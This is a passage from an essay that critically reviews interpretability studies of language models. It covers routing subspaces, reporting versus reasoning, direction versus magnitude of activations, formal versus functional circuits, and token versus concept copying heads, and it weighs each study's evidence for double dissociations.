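The subspaces at the question switched the answer to the other colour in the recipient's own text, without bringing in the donor's colour. This is good evidence that they route information. Steele and colleagues also removed these subspaces during ordinary runs and report that the models use them.

The claim of a single router needs some qualification. In larger models, the subspace for what Alice "used to believe" had no effect on what Alice believes now, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues point out that a subspace trained to tell two contexts apart isolates the difference between them by construction. Whether two contexts appear to share a router therefore depends partly on the contrast used in training, and the evidence for sharing is strongest when the contrast is with reality.

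### The colour a model reports and the colour it reasons with

The first paper also reports a double dissociation between reporting a value and reasoning with it. The prompt gives an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it names:

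| Model | Subspace trained on | Colour changes | Person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

Pythia couldn't apply the rule, so the test doesn't work on that model. In the other two models the effects cross, and each subspace fully controls its own answer, so the result isn't due to one intervention being weaker than the other. But in Falcon3, intervening on the colour subspace also changes the person answer about half the time, and Steele and colleagues don't consider that a clean double dissociation.

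The table has no random baseline of its own. The 58% from the earlier test can't serve as one, because all four off-target rates are below it. Without a baseline for these prompts, the 32% could mean that the two subspaces overlap, or that any subspace of this size would produce as high a rate. Each rate also comes from a single training run.

Steele and colleagues conclude that the value the model reports and the value it reasons with are causally separable. But a single stored colour could produce the same table. If an early component writes the colour into two directions in the activation, the model could read one to report the colour and the other to apply the rule. Patching either direction would then change only one answer, although both answers depend on the colour written by that component. Steele and colleagues themselves suggest that the two computations read the same value through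 different features.

The choice of layer makes this harder to judge, because the subspace searches in Qwen all used layer 34 of 36. The model may already be preparing to output a particular word that late, and the directions for "green" and "Ben" would then differ for that reason alone. Repeating the search in earlier layers would help. If one subspace there controls both answers, the model separates them only after retrieving the colour.

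Steele and colleagues acknowledge that another separation is incomplete. They trained one subspace for the cup's real colour and another for its colour in the painting. In Qwen and Falcon3, each subspace affected its own colour more than the other, but still affected the other too much for a full double dissociation. They also want to test the result on reporting and reasoning with more than one sorting rule. For now, the two papers make a good case for a router that is separate from the value it selects, and a weaker case that reporting and reasoning use separate values.

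### A crossover in which both repairs help

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared two properties of the same activation, its direction and its length. They disturbed one or the other at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M. For an activation $h$, they either multiplied the vector by $1 \pm \delta/\lVert h \rVert$ or rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

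$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h \rVert^2}\right).$$

Both changes move the vector by the same distance, $\delta$. Vardhan and Teja then measured the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token badly, and its grammar. The grammar test asks whether the model gives "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs". The undisturbed model passes 89.5% of the time. With $\delta = 5$, about a fifth to a third of a typical vector's length, the results were:

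| Disturbance | Increase in loss | Drop in grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3.76 | 1.6 points |
| Change of length | 0.70 | 20.4 points |

The effects cross, but the interventions are less closely matched than they look. By the last layer, the rotated vectors had moved about three times as far from their original values as the rescaled ones. This larger shift may explain some of the difference in loss, but it can't explain why rotation did less harm to grammar.

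More seriously, the two outcomes respond to different kinds of error. The grammar test compares the probabilities of two sentences, so damage that lowers both equally doesn't affect the result. The rotation raised the model's perplexity from 61 to about 2,600, which means it could hardly predict text, yet it still chose the right sentence 88% of the time. The length change stretches or shrinks vectors at random. If it stretches them in one sentence of a pair and shrinks them in the other, the disturbance itself could change which one gets the higher probability. Using the same random choices for both sentences would prevent this.

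Vardhan and Teja propose that direction mainly affects where attention heads read, while length acts through normalisation. To test this, they stored the outputs of attention or normalisation from an undisturbed run and inserted them into a disturbed one. The table shows how much of the increase in loss each repair removed, with the raw amount in brackets:

| Repair | After rotation | After change of length |
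|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4% (1.03) | 15.2% (0.10) |
| Normalisation | 13.7% (0.49) | 29.9% (0.20) |

Vardhan and Teja compare the two numbers in each row, but that comparison depends on using percentages. In raw loss, both repairs recover more after rotation, because rotation did about five times as much damage as the change of length. Comparing the numbers in each column avoids this problem. Attention repair recovers more than normalisation repair after rotation and less after a change of length, whichever unit is used. So the crossing is real, and the two repairs differ in more than overall strength.

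This graded crossover still doesn't establish two pathways, because each repair helps with both kinds of damage and neither removes even a third of it. Plaut's reading network also produced a graded crossover from shared components. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which lesions modern models and scores their language errors, cites Plaut's work with Shallice to show that graded damage can produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

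Normalisation repair also includes attention repair, assuming the two repairs cover the same layers. Attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream only after normalisation, so restoring the normalised vectors in a layer restores the outputs of its heads and MLPs. The only difference is that attention repair lets the MLPs respond to the disturbance. On this reading, the crossover means that the MLPs' response reduces the damage after a rotation and adds to it after a change of length. That would be an interesting finding about MLPs, but not evidence for separate attention and normalisation pathways.

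The pattern also varies between models. In Pythia-1.4B, attention repair again helped more after rotation (23.8% versus 2.0%). In OPT-1.3B, it helped more after a change of length (34.4% versus 27.0%). In TinyLlama, even the effect on loss reversed, with small changes of length doing about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja treat this as a serious limit on their conclusions.

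Their explanation for the grammar result rests on evidence that activation length carries information about grammar, not that the model uses it. They found that activations tend to be longer for words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree, but the correlation was only 0.14, so length accounts for about 2% of the variation in depth. Disturbing the lengths weakened the correlation, but that would almost certainly happen whether or not the model uses length. To show that it does, a researcher could give a word's activation the length typical of another depth and test whether the model makes the predicted agreement error.

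### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

In people, the brain regions that respond to language are largely separate from those that handle arithmetic or reasoning about other people's thoughts. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with functional ones, such as tracking objects or naming a country's capital.

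For each task, they ranked the model's connections by estimated importance and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved at least 85% of its performance. They then compared these circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number in either. Cross-task performance is how well one task's circuit does the other task, where 1 matches the full model. The medians were:

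| Measure | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cross-task performance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

(The last cell has two values because either circuit can do the other's task.)

The circuits show no dissociation when measured by overlap, because the grammar circuits overlap only slightly more with one another than with the functional circuits. An overlap of 0.11 is well above chance, since random circuits with a similar structure mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02. Even closely related tasks score far below 1. Three versions of one task, which involved choosing a larger number in a range of years, a range of prices or a sequence, overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31.

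Some of the overlap comes from components that serve every task. Each circuit included all the model's MLPs. Excluding the connections shared by all the circuits shrank each circuit by at least half, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task performance does show a crossing, in that formal circuits do better than functional ones on formal tasks and functional circuits do better on functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. The separation was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or single neurons. But the values are small, with a typical formal circuit recovering about a tenth of the full model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11).

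The circuits also differ in size, from 0.4% of the model's connections for choosing a pronoun's gender to 4.75% for naming the category a thing belongs to. Some of the largest circuits were also the best at tasks other than their own. Comparing circuits of equal size would remove the influence of size. Regrouping the tasks arbitrarily would be another easy control, since there are only 462 ways to choose five of the eleven tasks, counting the reversed version of one task. If many arbitrary groups separated from the rest as well as the formal tasks did, the division between formal and other tasks would mean little.

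Finding no dissociation in circuit overlap doesn't show that one mechanism handles grammar and everything else. Circuit searches can miss redundant routes, so two tasks may get different circuits even if the model could do both with the same components. Hanna and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which formal tasks draw on a loose pool of mechanisms and no single task needs them all. Their experiment also tests whether a circuit is sufficient when the rest of the model is patched, whereas Teuber's design would remove the grammar circuit from an intact model and measure performance on both kinds of task.

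Different symptoms can come from largely shared parts, as in Chater's examples, so overlap does not rule out a dissociation in behaviour either. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, some lesions made models answer like patients with Broca's aphasia and others like patients with Wernicke's aphasia. Even excluding heads with tied rankings, the two kinds of lesion shared 383 heads across the models, compared with 156 expected by chance.

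### Copying by token and copying by meaning

Psychologists who study reading distinguish a route that converts letters into sounds from one that goes directly from a whole word to its meaning. People with deep dyslexia have lost the first route and make errors of meaning. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models have two similar routes for copying text.

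Token heads copy one token at a time, while concept heads read from the end of a word that spans several tokens and copy the whole word's meaning. To find them, Feucht and colleagues patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence into one without the repetition. Patching a token head raises the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Patching a concept head just before a name that spans several tokens raises the probability of the name's second token. Few heads scored highly on both measures.

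They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages and had the model complete lists of words. In Llama-2-7b, the results formed a double dissociation:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Concept heads | Little change | Gets worse | Little change |

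The last column is a useful control. The model could still follow the list and copy familiar words after either removal, so neither removal simply destroyed its ability to copy. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers would provide a further baseline. Feucht and colleagues selected the concept heads on copied names and tested them on translation, so the test is reasonably independent of the selection. The token heads had an easier test, since copying nonsense is close to the task used to select them.

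When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased instead. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression. These errors resemble the patient's, and they are more informative than a drop in accuracy would be, because they preserve the meaning of the original text.

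Copying English words presumably still works after either set of heads is removed because the other set provides a second route. If so, removing both sets should make copying fail. If copying still worked, the model would have a third route.

The separation is clearer in some models than in others. Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation but suggest that the routes may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models. Even in Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads had a weaker effect on single-token words. The double dissociation is therefore evidence for two routes in the Llama models, but not for a division shared by all language models.

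A patching experiment by Feucht and colleagues adds evidence about what the concept heads carry. They copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt for the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. Llama-2-7b then tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child", which combines the meaning from the first prompt with the output language of the second.

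Patching another group, called function-vector heads because their outputs carry the task, changed the answer's language but kept its meaning, the reverse of the first patch's effect. When the donor translated from French into English and the recipient from German into Russian, the model gave the recipient's word in English. General damage to translation would not produce either patch's result, so the two patches are stronger evidence of separate roles than the removals alone.
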